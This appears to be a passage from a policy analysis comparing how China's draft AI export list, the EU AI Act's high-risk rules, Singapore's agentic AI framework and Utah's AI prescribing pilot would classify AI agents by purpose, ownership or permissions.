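The exporter has to decide whether its technology is on the list. The ministry says that most entries have specific technical indicators, which give companies a clear boundary. BIS defends the length of the American list in a similar way. Until the ministries adopt a final version, companies do not need a new licence under the draft, but before exporting anything on it they must register the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected price. They must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

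DeepSeek and MiniMax have already been through the procedure, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and the list was still a draft in early December.

Announcement No. 48 requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The third condition resembles the case of Manus, a startup that developed an agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators barred the purchase in April 2026, and Manus gave it up in August. 荣 thinks the case strongly influenced the new policy. That would explain why the draft focuses on the ownership of agent technology and does not address what an individual agent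 may do.

Foreign customers can still use the agents and models through an API, an app, a website or a software subscription, or run a lightweight version on their own devices, none of which counts as an export. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers is an export. A Chinese company that runs the model in its own cloud abroad is also exporting it, but can get an automatic licence because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

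This is close to the position BIS took in its old opinions on remote use, and the opposite of the one Washington took when it restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to security and to its competition with Washington. The exemption fits that aim because a customer with an API account learns little about how the agent works. But it doesn't address the risk from the agent's connections to other systems. A Chinese company could host an agent in Shanghai and give it administrator passwords to a foreign hospital's network without exporting anything under the ministry's definition.

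Published technology is also exempt. A company publishing listed technology for the first time can use an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as the company files. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit but are exempt through their open versions. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, because its developer keeps it closed.

Once an agent has been exported, later changes to it matter only if more technology leaves China. A Chinese developer that sends a foreign licensee an upgrade that crosses the planning threshold would presumably be making a new export. If the licensee gets the same improvement by plugging in a better American model, no technology has left China. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. It may have to do this often, since leading agents already handle 20-step tasks routinely.

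China is developing separate rules for agents' connections. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that Chinese standard-setters published draft safety requirements in July 2026 for how agents interact with each other and with external tools, and that they had recently approved a project to write a mandatory national standard. According to Geopolitechs, domestic law probably won't be enough because agents work across platforms, systems and borders, and much is likely to depend on international standards for identity and authorisation.

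### The EU's test of intended purpose

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold for general-purpose models, but its separate rules for "high-risk" systems depend on purpose. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts or medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which includes choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and helping judges to interpret the law. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

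Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a general-purpose agent can become high-risk without any technical change. For example, if the maker of an office agent starts advertising it as a way to rank job applicants, the agent then has a purpose on the list. Connecting the same agent to a company's bank account or live servers would not, by itself, give it a listed purpose.

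A customer can also change a system's purpose. Suppose the law firm's document assistant came with instructions for searching contracts, and the firm starts using it to rank applicants for a trainee post. Article 25, which expressly mentions general-purpose systems, treats a company that makes such a change as the provider of a high-risk system. The firm takes on the provider's duties, even if it only wrote a new prompt. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

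The original provider normally has to help by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose agents have good reason to include that statement in their terms. The law firm would then owe regulators documentation about a model it did not train and cannot inspect, so in practice its best course would be to stop using the assistant to rank applicants.

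The exceptions to Annex III come closer to a test of integration. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for someone else's assessment or improves work a person has already finished. An agent that copies details from CVs into a spreadsheet might qualify. An agent that ranks applicants usually won't, because ranking tends to involve profiling people, and a listed system that does so is always high-risk.

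Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, which raises the same problem of self-classification as export law. They must write down their reasons before they sell the system. A national authority can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

After a sale, the Act's test is whether a change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that expects to add a calendar tool and a payment tool next year can cover both in the original assessment. This resembles classifying agents by their declared maximum permissions, and it also tempts providers to declare too much.

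Companies have had trouble planning for these rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because technical standards were not ready. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples of which systems are high-risk. Those examples matter especially for general-purpose agents, because it is hard to tell how broadly a provider can describe an agent's purpose before the description covers a use listed in Annex III.

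### Singapore's advice on tools and access

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which comes much closer to control by permissions. It advises companies to assess an agent before deploying it, on factors such as the sensitivity of the data it can reach, its access to outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions can be reversed. It then advises them to give the agent only the tools and data its task requires, and to decide when a person must approve its actions.

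Under these criteria, the agent that can make bank transfers would get more attention than the one with 200 read-only databases, the opposite of the result under China's tool threshold. The model's capability matters less, although the framework also covers the task's complexity and the agent's autonomy.

The framework is voluntary. Each company classifies its own agents, and nobody issues a licence or checks the result. The framework recommends testing before deployment, a gradual rollout and continued monitoring, so a company that follows it would notice when an agent's access had grown. Two banks could still rate identical agents differently. That does little harm in a guide to good practice, but under an export list, one bank would need a licence and the other would not.

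### Utah's list of acne treatments

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 sets a binding limit on an AI's permissions. With the state's approval, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The same list would apply to a stronger or weaker model.

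A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the physician moves from approver to observer while the AI keeps the same tools.

If the physician finds no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but it would be a poor standard for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

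The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. The stages count patients, so if Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 400th, the state could learn little about the new one from the earlier record. A sensible version of the rule would restart the count after a major change to the model, or at least require review of every decision again for a while. The first stage also relies on physicians reading what they approve, which Anthropic's paid testers mostly failed to do.

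### The rules applied to the three deployments

Singapore's framework and Utah's pilot rely mainly on permissions, while China's draft and the EU Act could apply to the three deployments without referring to permissions. The table assumes that a Chinese company supplies the agent in the second column and that the agent in the third is on sale or in use in the EU.

| Deployment | China's draft | EU high-risk rules |
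|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | A licence if the supplier transfers agent technology above a threshold, and none if the law firm uses it online | Not high-risk for searching contracts, but high-risk if the firm ranks applicants with it |
| Coding agent | The same, although its technology is more likely to meet the planning threshold | Usually not high-risk, whatever passwords it has |
| Targeting component | Banned if it meets a threshold and counts as mainly for defence | Outside the Act if its purpose is exclusively military |

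The gap is clearest for the coding agent. Its danger comes from its credentials for live systems, yet neither column would change if the software company added or removed those credentials. EU rules could cover the agent if its provider intended it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but most coding agents have no such purpose. Singapore's framework does address the credentials, but the company doesn't have to follow it.

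Utah's method would be hard to extend to that agent. The state could approve a complete list of acne treatments because the list is short and doctors know what each one does. Officials could not write an equivalent list for a command line, so they would have to describe the agent's sandbox instead.
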